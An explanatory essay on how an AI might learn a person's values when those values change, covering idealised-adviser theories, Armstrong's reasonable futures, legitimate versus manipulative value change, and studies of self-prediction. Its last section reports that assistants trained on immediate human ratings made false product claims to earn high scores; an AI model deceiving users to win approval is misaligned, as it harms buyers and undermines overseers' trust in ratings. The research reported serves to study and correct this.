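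In a 1995 critique of these theories, the philosopher Connie Rosati doubted that the adviser's wishes would matter to the person even if such an adviser were possible. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of someone who freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser must feel empathy to grasp how much this hurts. If the actual person has none, the adviser's concern may not matter to them, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. Rosati also doubted that one adviser could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and a callous one. Anyone flexible enough to do that might lack the settled character needed to prefer either.

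Norlin replies that Rosati shows that the adviser is hard to imagine but does not prove it impossible. He also notes that her arguments concern people who know everything about their options. They do not apply to an account that limits the information to what the actual person could know, which is a point in favour of something like Brandt's test.

Two other replies defend the adviser's authority. Beaulieu's 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, treats a person's ideals as part of their existing motives, so it does not leave out questions about what kind of person to become. Armstrong's procedure already does this, because it counts meta-preferences among a person's preferences. Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's assumption that something can be good for a person only if they can care about it. That may rescue a theory of well-being, but it is less useful to a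 value learner, because an AI that pursued goods its user could never care about would no longer be serving her preferences.

Muehlhauser and Williamson reply by replacing the single adviser with a parliament of possible selves. The AI simulates versions of the person that start at different times and develop along different paths, then appoints some of them to vote and trade on the choice. The members are expected to disagree, and none has to live several lives and forget them, so the proposal deals with the first three of Sobel's objections. The members may still look down on the actual person's life.

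No member of the parliament has lived every life, so each may misjudge the lives it hasn't lived. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, a random selection would produce what Muehlhauser and Williamson call "a vote by the mad". Accurate simulations might also be people themselves, whom the AI could harm. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept some inaccuracy because their aim is to help an AI learn roughly what is good for someone, not to define "good". This defence is reasonable for choices between fairly similar lives, but weaker for the largest decisions, where the members know least about each other's lives.

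### Experiences that change the person judging

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul studied decisions that involve both difficulties. Someone who becomes a parent learns what it is like, which they could not have learned beforehand, and comes to care about different things. They cannot work out in advance how good the new life would be for them, and the future self who could tell them will have different values.

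None of the four accounts handles this well. Brandt's available information includes statistics and other parents' reports, but not what parenthood would be like for this particular person. Railton's A+ would know this, but it is hard to see how A+ could learn it without also acquiring a parent's attachments. Smith's coherence requirement does not favour either outlook, since a childless person's and a parent's can both be coherent.

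Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they stay single. In Yudkowsky's terms, this person may be muddled. An AI could recognise the muddle and decline to guess, but the person would stay single while it waited, and so would prefer being married.

Paul suggested that people should choose partly on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. An AI can ask the present person about that without simulating anyone, but the answer belongs in u_present and does not help specify u_future. For such choices, the AI may have to leave u_future blank or compute a separate version for each option.

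### Why an improved self should have authority

David Enoch's 2005 article "Why Idealize?" challenged everyone who bases a person's good on what they would want under better conditions. As Sobel's 2009 article explains the argument, putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the correct time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, no reading could be wrong and the battery would not matter. Philosophers who say that desires make things good treat desires like this second watch, so Enoch thought they had no reason to improve the desires first. They get absurd results from actual desires in cases like the poisoned glass, but if they idealise, they seem to be adjusting the method until it produces answers they already accept on other grounds.

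Sobel replied that the facts to get right are those about the options. Researchers who want to know which ice cream someone likes best will cleanse the person's palate between flavours and vary the order. This helps the person respond to how each flavour really tastes, and the researchers can do it without knowing the winner in advance. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of something is in a sense not a desire for that thing as it is. Enoch was not persuaded and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

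Sobel's reply is convincing about information and imagination, but it does not justify the other improvements. The dieter already knows what bacon tastes like, so giving her more self-control, or removing cravings she disapproves of, would not make her picture of it more accurate. If no adviser can accurately picture every life, as Sobel argued in 1994, then even the justification for information and imagination covers only the lives that one person can compare. Sobel himself says that an idealisation loses its strong rationale to the extent that it cannot provide such a picture.

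Muehlhauser and Williamson's view suggests a different answer to Enoch. If idealisation is only a tool for finding out what is good for someone, then improving it makes it more accurate, like changing the watch's battery. This defence works only if there is something for the tool to find. Armstrong cannot easily use it, because he largely accepted Steiner's argument that there are no "actual preferences" behind the synthesis. He could still appeal to the person's own present wish to be better informed or more disciplined, in which case the improved self has as much authority as the present person gives it.

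### When idealisations disagree

Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealise a person and that they may lead to very different values. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, but cannot explain why to the present Joe. Galaxy Joe says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Perhaps he has seen something precious that his earlier self cannot see, or has turned into an alien with a human past. A more ordinary case is a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist may regard the novel as brainwashing before reading it, but will think afterwards that it helped them see more clearly.

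Full information does not determine a single idealised version of a person, because it leaves conflicts between basic values unresolved and the result may depend on the order in which the person learned things. Designers could instead choose the idealisation method based on the person's actual attitudes, but people have conflicting views about how they should reflect, and some would choose methods that locked in their mistakes. Basing the choice on the person's idealised attitudes would be circular, because those attitudes depend on the method. For example, someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably endorse the brainwashing.

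All four accounts are vulnerable to this argument. Brandt's and Railton's idealised people may differ because one knows much more than the other, and Smith relies on a convergence that may not happen. Yudkowsky's spread would at least reflect the disagreement if the AI tried several methods. But when he refers to "the people we wished we were", he assumes that a person has a reasonably clear ideal. *CEV*, a forum post on coherence and extrapolation, suggests that people's ideals diverge more than the wants they form under everyday constraints, so further extrapolation makes agreement harder.

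Carlsmith allows that some of the disagreement may not matter. Different methods may converge, and even if they do not, hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its resources eating bricks or torturing cats. His idealised selves can therefore rule some things out without agreeing on what would be best. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should listen more readily to a distant self's "no" than to its "yes". The dieter's AI assistant could build u_future in several ways and rely on it most where the versions agree. They would probably all object to the assistant secretly adding fat to her food, while still disagreeing about Sunday's bacon.

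Carlsmith thinks that when a person's possible idealised selves disagree, the person has to choose which of them to listen to, and that this choice partly creates the person's values. An AI that picked one idealisation for the dieter would be making that choice for her.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) would leave this specification to the user. Its authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is a research proposal, not company policy. In its model of "consented guidance", users authorise an AI to help them align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals. The paper contrasts this with "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals. Users could also choose an assistant that simply follows instructions.

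The dieter clearly consented to guidance, since she asked the assistant to refuse her on Fridays. Her consent settles who may choose the higher goal, but not how long the choice should last. If she withdraws her consent after months of misery, the assistant will have to decide whether she has changed her mind or is having the kind of lapse she asked it to guard against.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that it is unclear what aligning an AI with a person means once the person's preferences change or conflict, and proposes aligning it with the ideal of a good assistant instead. A good assistant might reasonably suggest the Sunday plan and ask again on a day when she is not hungry. It would not need a theory of her perfect self to do this, but it would need a view about which changes of mind it should respect.

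## Deciding which futures count as reasonable

By next year, the dieter might abandon her diet because she has read better evidence about exercise, become tired of being hungry, or spent months watching a bacon company's advertisements. She could end up with the same preference in each case, so an AI that looked only at her at the end of the year could not tell these changes apart. Armstrong's restriction to reasonable futures therefore also applies to how her preferences change.

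### How the AI turns futures into a weight

Armstrong introduced reasonable futures to fill gaps in a person's preferences, such as the dieter's missing opinion about liposuction. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, the AI does the same calculation for each value, such as "I want to avoid liposuction". A *history* is a complete course her life could take from today. For every history h and future day t, the AI estimates w(t, h), the weight from 0 to 100 that she would then give the value.

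The AI starts by selecting histories that meet two conditions. The dieter must form a relevant opinion, because a life in which nobody mentions liposuction gives no evidence of what she would think about it. Her values must also develop "naturally", without undue influence from the AI. The AI then assigns probabilities to the selected histories. Its own behaviour affects many of them, so it has to assume some sensible policy for itself while it does the calculation. One way to write the discounted average is:

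W(h) = (1 − γ) × sum of γ^t × w(t, h) over all future days t

expected weight = sum of p(h) × W(h) over the selected histories

Here p(h) is the probability of a history h, and γ is the daily discount factor, 999/1000. Multiplying by 1 − γ keeps the result between 0 and 100. The AI then uses the expected weight instead of the present weight when it builds U.

The selected histories do not have to be possible. To find out whether the dieter wants slimness for its own sake, the AI can imagine that she miraculously becomes slim without getting healthier or happier, and that she gets those benefits without becoming slim. Armstrong did not define the set of histories or their probabilities, though he called their exact definitions vitally important and said he would return to them.

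### Two descriptions of liposuction

The dieter's view of liposuction depends on whether she first hears that "lazy people can cheat" with it or that "efficient people can optimise". Suppose the "lazy" description gives her an objection of weight 80 that never fades, while the "efficient" one gives her no objection. Under Armstrong's 2019 rule for meta-preferences, the AI will book the operation unless her expected objection is above 40.

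| Probabilities | Expected objection | Bacon and surgery | Strict dieting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lazy" 70%, "efficient" 30% | 56 | 54 | **70** |
| "Lazy" 30%, "efficient" 70% | 24 | **86** | 70 |

The two rows differ only in what the AI assumes the woman will hear, and that assumption determines whether she has an operation.

The decision can also depend on when she hears a description, which the table assumes is today. If she hears it a year from now, her objection is 0 for the first 365 days, and discounting reduces the "lazy" weight from 80 to about 55.5. With a 70% chance of the "lazy" description, the expected objection is then 38.9 and the AI books the surgery after all. Designers could start the average on the day she forms a view, but Armstrong's conditions apply to whole histories rather than to the days within them.

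The condition that she must have an opinion needs careful wording too. Armstrong wrote that she should not be indifferent in the selected histories. If the AI took this literally and dropped every history in which her objection is 0, only the "lazy" histories would remain, and the expected objection would be 80 regardless of the probabilities. To avoid this bias, the AI should check that she has considered the question, whatever she concluded.

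The probabilities have no obvious source. If the AI uses the chance that she will actually hear each description, clinics can change her estimated values by buying more advertisements. If it gives every description an equal chance, the estimate depends on how many descriptions it lists, and adding "busy people can save time" would lower its estimate of her objection.

### Which causes of change should count

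Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton write in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences change through learning, reflection, deliberate choice, adaptation and drift. Other people or an AI can also change them by manipulation.

Preference changes that come from learning have the strongest claim to count as reasonable. If the dieter discovers that walking would do more for her health than skipping meals, the AI can treat her new preference as what she would have wanted all along. But correcting a false belief does not always determine what should replace it. Armstrong describes someone who thinks that eating pigs is acceptable because they have no souls, and that liposuction is wrong because it defiles a human form that does have one. He treats this belief about souls as false and describes three common responses to losing it. The person might decide that complex thought and the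 ability to suffer are what matter, and stop eating pigs. They might decide that "defilement" makes no sense, and accept all human enhancements. Or they might keep both verdicts and defend them as natural and traditional. The same correction can lead to three different sets of values, so the AI still has to estimate which one this person would choose.

Reflection might help the person choose between them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that an AI could model people as reasoners with limited time and thought, and infer what they would want if they thought harder. The thought experiments in Armstrong's reasonable futures have a similar purpose, but he warns that the more weight the AI gives to philosophy, the more likely it is to lose something the person cares about. For example, a dieter who reasoned her way to a single principle about health might no longer value Sunday's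 bacon.

People can also deliberately change what they value, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it better. The later preference need not be better informed or more rational than the earlier one. The best reason to count it is that the person chose to develop it, and an AI that ignored it would hold them to tastes they were trying to outgrow.

Adaptation is more doubtful, because people adjust their wants to what is available in oppressive conditions as well as comfortable ones. Someone with no chance of an education may stop wanting one. If an AI counted that change as reasonable, it would have the least reason to offer an education to the people who had gone without one the longest.

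Armstrong counts the future in which the dieter gives up as reasonable, but her change of mind combines learning with adaptation. After six months she has learned how unpleasant dieting is, but her new story about herself may be partly a way to make failure hurt less. An AI could try to separate the two with one of Armstrong's impossible histories, in which she remembers six hungry months but is not hungry or ashamed now. If she still wants to stop dieting in that history, what she learned is enough to explain the change.

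Preferences can drift for no particular reason, as when someone stops liking apples and starts liking oranges. An AI then has good reason to buy oranges after the change, but no reason to think the person is mistaken about wanting apples today. Armstrong's expected weight does not make this distinction, because it combines all future days into one number.

Read literally, Armstrong's condition against manipulation covers only the AI's influence, so it would allow a future in which a cult or an advertiser remade the dieter's values without the AI's involvement. Designers would have to extend the condition to other people's influence without ruling out every future in which a friend persuaded her of something.

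Excluding too many futures is also a mistake. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that counted only futures in which nobody influenced the dieter would avoid causing illegitimate changes but would prevent legitimate ones.

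### Four tests for a path

Causes can be hard to separate even in hindsight, so an AI would need a test it could apply to a predicted history. It could ask whether the present person would endorse how the change comes about. Armstrong relied on a similar idea in the comments on his 2019 post *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*. A reader imagined a wizard who brainwashes someone into becoming a willing slave, and thought most people would want to reverse this even against the victim's new wishes. Armstrong replied that the victim previously had preferences about their future selves, and that reversing the brainwashing would partly satisfy them.

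This test gives the present person some protection, but they may approve each step of a path without approving its end. A critic of Ammann's account gave the example of being paid a million dollars to take a pill that makes the person 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept. The present person may also reject a fair process only because they dislike where it leads. The dieter might refuse to endorse reading about nutrition if she suspected it would weaken her resolve.

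Another test is whether the AI could explain the change to the present person, an idea close to Yudkowsky's measure of distance. It would exclude futures in which she comes to want something she cannot now understand. But it does not help with liposuction, because each description is already a short explanation she would accept. The test may also exclude worthwhile changes that people understand only from experience, such as learning to love difficult music.

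The AI could instead check whether the order of arguments affects the result. It would predict the dieter's view after she had heard both descriptions of liposuction, once in each order. If her objection ended up at about 50 both times, the AI could use 50. If she agreed with whichever description she heard last, that would show she had no settled view. This improves on the calculation in the table because the result no longer depends on which description she is more likely to hear. But ten arguments have more than 3.6 million orders, so an AI would have to sample them, and someone must still decide which arguments to include. A stable result can also come from an unacceptable process, such as an addictive drug that might produce the same craving whatever the person had heard beforehand.

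Ammann herself judges a change by how far people direct it themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. In her series *The Value Change Problem*, she defends the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate change, partly through stories about people who come to love jazz. One man falls asleep at a concert, suspects that he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he appreciates the music. A woman comes to love jazz through a cult that uses coercive persuasion and drugs. Because they end up with the same taste, any difference in legitimacy must come from how they acquired it. Ammann also describes someone who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps showing them videos. They could have stopped watching, but they never set out to change, and the system may have encouraged compulsive viewing. She considers this case neither clearly legitimate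 nor clearly illegitimate.

A reader objected that some good changes do not allow people to stop halfway, just as it is dangerous to stop in the middle of a hanging bridge. The dieter who asked for Friday refusals similarly did not want to be able to change course on Friday. Under Ammann's test, that arrangement would be easier to defend if she could cancel it on Saturday morning.

These tests give different results for the dieter who gives up. She would not endorse giving up today, although she could easily understand an explanation of it. The change probably doesn't depend on the order of events, since Armstrong's AI predicts it in most reasonable futures. She could also resume the diet whenever she liked. Armstrong counts this change, so present endorsement cannot be his only test.

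### Why Armstrong turned to present answers

In his 2019 work on present preferences, Armstrong still used the word "reasonable", but now to describe the situations in which people make judgements. If someone passes a restaurant and thinks they would like sushi, that thought is evidence of a preference. The AI can also use what another person would have thought if they had passed the same restaurant.

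*One-step hypothetical preferences* limits these imagined situations. A hypothetical is a short event, such as a friend's question or something on television, that leads a person to picture a situation and judge it. It must be the first such event within a short period, perhaps a week, so that earlier ones have not changed the person. The person does not need to answer aloud, and the AI only has to estimate what they would think. Armstrong calls this a "minimum extrapolation", since it shows how someone would react to a new problem without making them any wiser.

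In the liposuction example, the AI would now estimate the dieter's immediate reaction to each description instead of following her opinion for years. This leaves much less time for hunger, advertising or the AI itself to change her, but her reaction could still depend on how each description is worded.

The same problem appears in a smaller example. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone at various times and in various words what they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question mentions, accurately, that the violin is handmade. The AI could take the average, decide that one time of day represents the person better, or ask whether their liking for handmade objects is genuine. In practice, it could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to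 the violin changed, which would taint any further answers.

A reader asked whether the earlier answers might be the distorted ones, since people's opinions usually become more valid when they think for longer. This challenges the decision to rely on first reactions instead of possible futures. The reader's view is convincing when further thought brings in relevant facts, such as what similar violins cost, but Armstrong's is more convincing when the questions create the opinion. To tell which was happening, an AI would again need a view about which ways of changing one's mind are acceptable.

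### Judging a life one has not lived

Armstrong's example of a person who might become poor shows why he did not fully trust either present or future preferences. He compares three claims about what that person would do with money:

- If they were poor, they would put spending before saving.
- They now say that, if they were poor, they would put saving before spending.
- They now say that, if they were poor, they would ask their personal accountant.

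The AI can discard the answer about the accountant because it rests on a false picture of poverty. The preference for saving is genuine now, but it would change if the person became poor, and they might then resent their earlier self for imposing it. The preference for spending depends on how they became poor, which the AI might influence. Armstrong did not choose between saving and spending. He expected a good procedure to reach an acceptable outcome whichever it favoured. This is plausible for a household budget, which can include some of each, but less so for a decision like selling the family home.

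Armstrong suggested that the AI avoid stranger situations. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* measures distance in moral terms, so ancient China is further from modern people than *Star Wars* is. One example is a world with a race of beings who want to be slaves. People normally assume that slaves are unwilling, so their objection to slavery gives less guidance there. Freeing the slaves would frustrate them, and changing their preferences by force raises further moral problems. Armstrong thinks it would be better not to create such a world, and proposes that the AI automatically penalise such situations. Other preferences can outweigh the penalty, including a person's considered willingness to accept new ways of living.

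One reader worried that this unfairly favours the way things are now, since people in a very different world could use the same argument to preserve their values. Armstrong accepted the bias because he aimed to synthesise the values of a specific person at a specific time. Another reader offered a defence that does not depend on whose values came first. An AI that maximises will seek out situations it has greatly overrated and may bring about something terrible, whereas if it underrates a good situation, it only misses an opportunity. This is a good reason for caution where an AI's estimates are least reliable.

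Relying on present answers can also limit people's moral growth. Armstrong (2019) acknowledges that many people see such growth as part of who they are, and he leaves open how to accommodate it. People can have present preferences about how they should change, such as wanting to adopt any view for which they hear a convincing argument. Armstrong accepts these preferences only if a short stream of information could meet their condition. Without this limit, a preference for believing any long theory that sounded convincing would bring back all the futures he was trying to exclude. But the limit also rules out the preference of someone who wants to spend a year reading before deciding how to live.

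Armstrong's agenda still gives later preferences some influence, since it allows the AI to average a person's preferences over a short or longer period. A shorter period gives more influence to momentary urges, while a longer one leaves more room for manipulation and drift. In a later comment, Armstrong described the goal as having an AI construct "reasonable extensions of human values". He also told AXRP that an old concept sometimes has one real successor in a new situation and sometimes several. If the same is true of a person's values, even a perfect selection of futures may not give a single answer.

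### Whether "reasonable" assumes the right values

Ammann judges whether a change in someone's values is legitimate by how it came about. The change also alters the standard by which the person judges the result, but she thinks people can still assess the process. If she is right, designers could define reasonable futures without first deciding what the dieter should want. This works well in extreme cases, since designers who disagree about whether the dieter should want bacon can still agree that an AI should not drug her or operate on her brain to change her mind.

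Ordinary cases need more judgement. Hunger, a friend's encouragement and an advertisement can each change the dieter's mind, and knowing all the causes would not show which influence was undue. One of Ammann's readers pointed out that antidepressants, like heroin, change what people want by acting on the brain, though few people would object to antidepressants for that reason. Consent explains part of the difference, but people may consent to a treatment without knowing what it will do to them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* finds no obvious way to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in preferences.

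Armstrong suggests in his agenda that defining manipulation may require a simplified version of a person's utility function. This need not be circular, because the AI would need to know only a small part of the person's values in advance. The dieter may already have clear views about influence, for instance that friends may argue with her but companies should not exploit her when she is hungry. The AI could use those views to select futures, and then use the futures to learn what she would think about liposuction.

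This is less reliable for people whose views about influence are the product of manipulation. A committed cult member may approve of everything the cult does to change people. To exclude the cult's influence, designers would have to overrule the member's present preferences with a standard of their own. They would still be overruling the member if they called the standard procedural, but they can keep it narrow enough for people with very different values to accept.

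Ammann leaves open the possibility that legitimacy comes in degrees, which would suit Armstrong's calculation. An AI could give doubtful histories less weight without excluding them. Suppose the dieter has a 70% chance of hearing the "efficient" description, and that in all of those histories it comes from clinics' advertising. If those histories count in full, her expected objection to surgery is 24. If they count half as much as the others, it rises to about 37, and if they do not count at all, it is 80. The AI would decide against surgery if they counted less than about 43% as much as the others. Designers who agree that the weight should be well below that do not need to agree on an exact figure to reach the same decision.

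## How well future preferences can be predicted

Armstrong's calculation needs an estimate of how strongly the dieter would hold each of her values on every future day. The AI could ask her for a forecast or predict her answers with a model. Psychologists have tested people's forecasts of themselves over periods of up to ten years. The evidence on machine forecasts is newer and covers much shorter periods.

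### How well people predict themselves

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 adults about changes in their personalities, values and preferences. In the largest study, 7,519 people described their current personality on a standard questionnaire. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected to answer ten years later. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered from the past decade. The same gap appeared when 2,717 people rated values such as success and security, and when 7,130 people said whether their best friend and their favourite food, music, hobby and type of holiday had changed or would change.

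Memory may exaggerate past change, so Quoidbach and colleagues turned to a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely each pair of scores matched, with 1 meaning no change. The match was 0.52 for actual change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, which suggests that people remembered the amount of change about right but predicted too little. But the survey used a different questionnaire. In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, Jarrett (2013) considered this a serious weakness.

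Jarrett also repeated a more damaging criticism, that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose the dieter scores 50 for extraversion and thinks she is equally likely to score 40 or 60 in ten years. Her best single forecast is 50, which counts as no change, although she is certain that she will move by 10 points. In general, if c is a person's current score and X is their uncertain future score, then

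|c − E(X)| ≤ E|c − X|

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The left side is the change implied by the person's best forecast, and the right side is the change they should expect on average. Even a perfect forecaster could therefore seem to suffer from the illusion. The questions about favourites have a similar flaw. Someone with a 30% chance of changing each of five favourites should answer "same" every time, but will change 1.5 of them on average.

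Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this criticism by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", which does not require predicting the direction of change. The gap remained, though this study also relied on memory. In another study, of 170 people, one group would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while the other would pay only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago today. Jarrett pointed out that the second group might have disliked the band's later albums or already seen it many times. The price difference is therefore weak evidence that people fail to foresee changes in their taste.

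In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) measured change directly by testing the same people twice. They tested 155 American students a year apart and 203 graduating students four months apart. On average, the students changed more than they had predicted and were especially bad at foreseeing decline. In the one-year study, students whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, but their scores dropped by 12.3. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of 7.7 points and gained 13.1.

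Part of this gap is probably measurement error. People who answer the same questionnaire twice give slightly different answers, and the difference counts as change nobody could have predicted. Sorting people by whether their scores rose or fell exaggerates both groups' prediction errors. The general pattern did not appear on a ten-item personality test, which was more reliable than the five-item one. But random error does not explain why the students overestimated their net improvement. Molouki and colleagues suggest that people's aspirations influence their predictions. If so, an AI that asked the dieter what she will want next year would get a mixture of a forecast and an ideal.

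People do not always expect too little change. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, studied 2,390 Americans who rated their lives from 0 to 10 on three occasions, about nine years apart. On the second occasion, they also predicted their rating ten years ahead. About 38% expected the right amount of change, 36% too little and 26% too much. Younger adults tended to be too optimistic, and older ones too pessimistic. People's forecasts had a correlation of 0.36 with their later ratings, whereas their ratings when they made the forecasts had a correlation of 0.52. An AI would therefore have predicted these people's later satisfaction better from their current satisfaction than from their forecasts. Life satisfaction is not a preference, but any forecast of preferences should likewise have to be more accurate than assuming that nothing will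 change.

People also misjudge how much others change. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change on average over a lifetime. They thought personality traits changed less than nearly all the other characteristics. In long-running surveys of 166,971 people, the traits changed about as much as income, self-esteem and life satisfaction, and often more. An AI could use such surveys to estimate how much change is normal at the dieter's age. It could not use them to predict which way she will change, because an average can stay level while individuals change in opposite directions.

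### Forecasting on an empty stomach

Projection bias is the tendency to overestimate how similar one's future tastes will be to one's present ones. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) presents evidence of the bias from several areas of life and develops a formal model of it. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) describe hunger as perhaps the clearest case. Everyone has often been hungry and then full, so lack of experience cannot explain the mistake.

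The lecture notes *Predictably Misbehaving* describe a study of shoppers that shows why the effect of hunger on choices is hard to test. In the study, 51% of shoppers who had not eaten a muffin bought food they had not planned to buy, compared with 34% of those who had eaten one. But the hungry shoppers may have been buying food for later that day, which would not be a mistake. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, avoided this problem by asking office workers to choose a healthy or unhealthy snack a week in advance. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they were hungry. They knew at which of these two times the snack would arrive. Their hunger when choosing did not affect how hungry they would be a week later, but it still significantly affected what they chose.

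A simple way to write this bias is to treat a person's forecast as a mixture:

forecast = (1 − α)·u_future + α·u_present

Here α is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. The equation has the same form as the averaging proposal, so an AI that used the dieter's own forecast as u_future would count her present preferences twice. Her actual future preferences would get a weight of λ(1 − α) instead of λ.

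This can change whether the assistant orders her bacon. She rates a Friday without bacon 70 today and will rate it 20 next year, while she rates a Friday with bacon 40 both times. If λ is 0.8 and the forecast is accurate, the weighted average is 30 without bacon and 40 with it, so the assistant orders bacon. If α is 0.4, she predicts that she will rate a Friday without bacon 40 next year. The average without bacon is then 46, so the assistant refuses to order bacon, even though its designers meant to give her future preferences 80% of the weight.

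The assistant could reduce the error by asking her at several times of day. This would help with ordinary hunger, which comes and goes within hours, but she has never dieted for six months and has no comparable experience to judge it by.

### Separating a change of mind from noise

To detect a change in someone's preferences, an AI needs to know how much their answers vary when nothing important has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in five sessions about two days apart. The patients differed in up to eight features, including their number of dependants, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

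On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when they found the choice difficult, considered more features, or thought for longer. This limits how accurately a model can predict their answers, because even a model that always gave a person's usual answer would be wrong whenever they gave a different one.

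To look for changes in how people decided, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients, using a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models for two sessions agree on 80% of pairs, and would agree on 50% by chance, the stability is 0.6. Stability was slightly lower when more time had passed between sessions (correlation −0.12).

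Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median of each measure of stability. Of the 404 people, 147 were stable on both measures and 153 were unstable on both, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.65. Another 55 often changed their answers while their models stayed similar, which looks like noise around a settled view. The other 49 answered the repeated comparisons consistently while their models shifted, which is closer to a real change in what mattered to them. This separation is imperfect, because a model fitted to 60 noisy answers will vary between sessions even if the person's values stay the same.

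Even a real shift can have more than one explanation. The people who gave stable answers relied on fewer features over time. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired. An AI should follow their later choices in the first case and their earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is right for a given person, and need to collect people's reasons as well.

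Instability made people much harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. In three of four tests, the error rate for the unstable group also rose as people answered more questions after training. These models mostly predict present preferences. They predict actual future preferences only over a week or two, but the dieter's assistant would have to predict a year or more ahead.

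### What machines can predict

Keswani and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, GPT-2, on half of the pooled choices from all participants. It made more errors than the individual networks in every group, which suggests that data about other people are a poor substitute for data about the person. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far weaker than current models, so this comparison does not show how well a modern language model could simulate an individual.

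All these models predicted more choices of a kind they had already seen. An AI must also estimate preferences that a person has never expressed, a problem that de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes to solve by inferring values from other values. A music service can predict someone's taste from that of similar listeners, but nobody has comparable data about a new technology or an unusual personal situation. People manage without such data. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, because it would threaten their health. He suggests that an AI calculate the value V of an outcome o in a similar way:

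V(o) = r(o) + sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

In this formula, r(o) is how much the person values the outcome o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of x, according to the person's beliefs. Suppose the dieter gives good health a value of 100 and poor health 0. She believes that strict dieting would raise her chance of good health from 40% to 80%, while a daily walk would raise it only to 50%. If nothing else matters to her, dieting is worth 40 and walking 10. Suppose she is right about the 40%, but the true chances are 60% with dieting and 70% with walking. If the AI uses these chances in the formula, dieting is worth 20 and walking 30.

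The formula therefore predicts her present preferences if the AI uses her own beliefs, and one kind of idealised preference if it uses accurate beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of the two an AI should serve, and gives the example of someone who smokes only because they think it is nearly harmless. To predict what the dieter will actually want next year, the AI would also need to forecast her future beliefs and any change in her basic values.

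De Font-Reaulx reports no experiment. His method needs a reliable list of the things a person values for their own sake, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough to infer one. The method also would not settle Wei Dai's doubt about which physical systems have conscious experiences.

Another approach is to predict the consequences of advice and show them to whoever rates it. Developers often train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes an assistant more likely to give answers that people rate highly. People usually give these ratings before they know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which a model simulates what the user would do and what would happen next, and an evaluator rates the assistant after seeing the simulated outcome. A language model served as the evaluator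 during training, but the researchers tested the finished assistants on 200 people.

Each participant received a shopping requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked an assistant about products whose features they could not see. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and were allowed to return it, and all participants rated the assistant again. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with the maximum for buying at the lowest available price.

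| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. Training on immediate ratings had encouraged false claims, such as saying that a television had 8K resolution when it did not.

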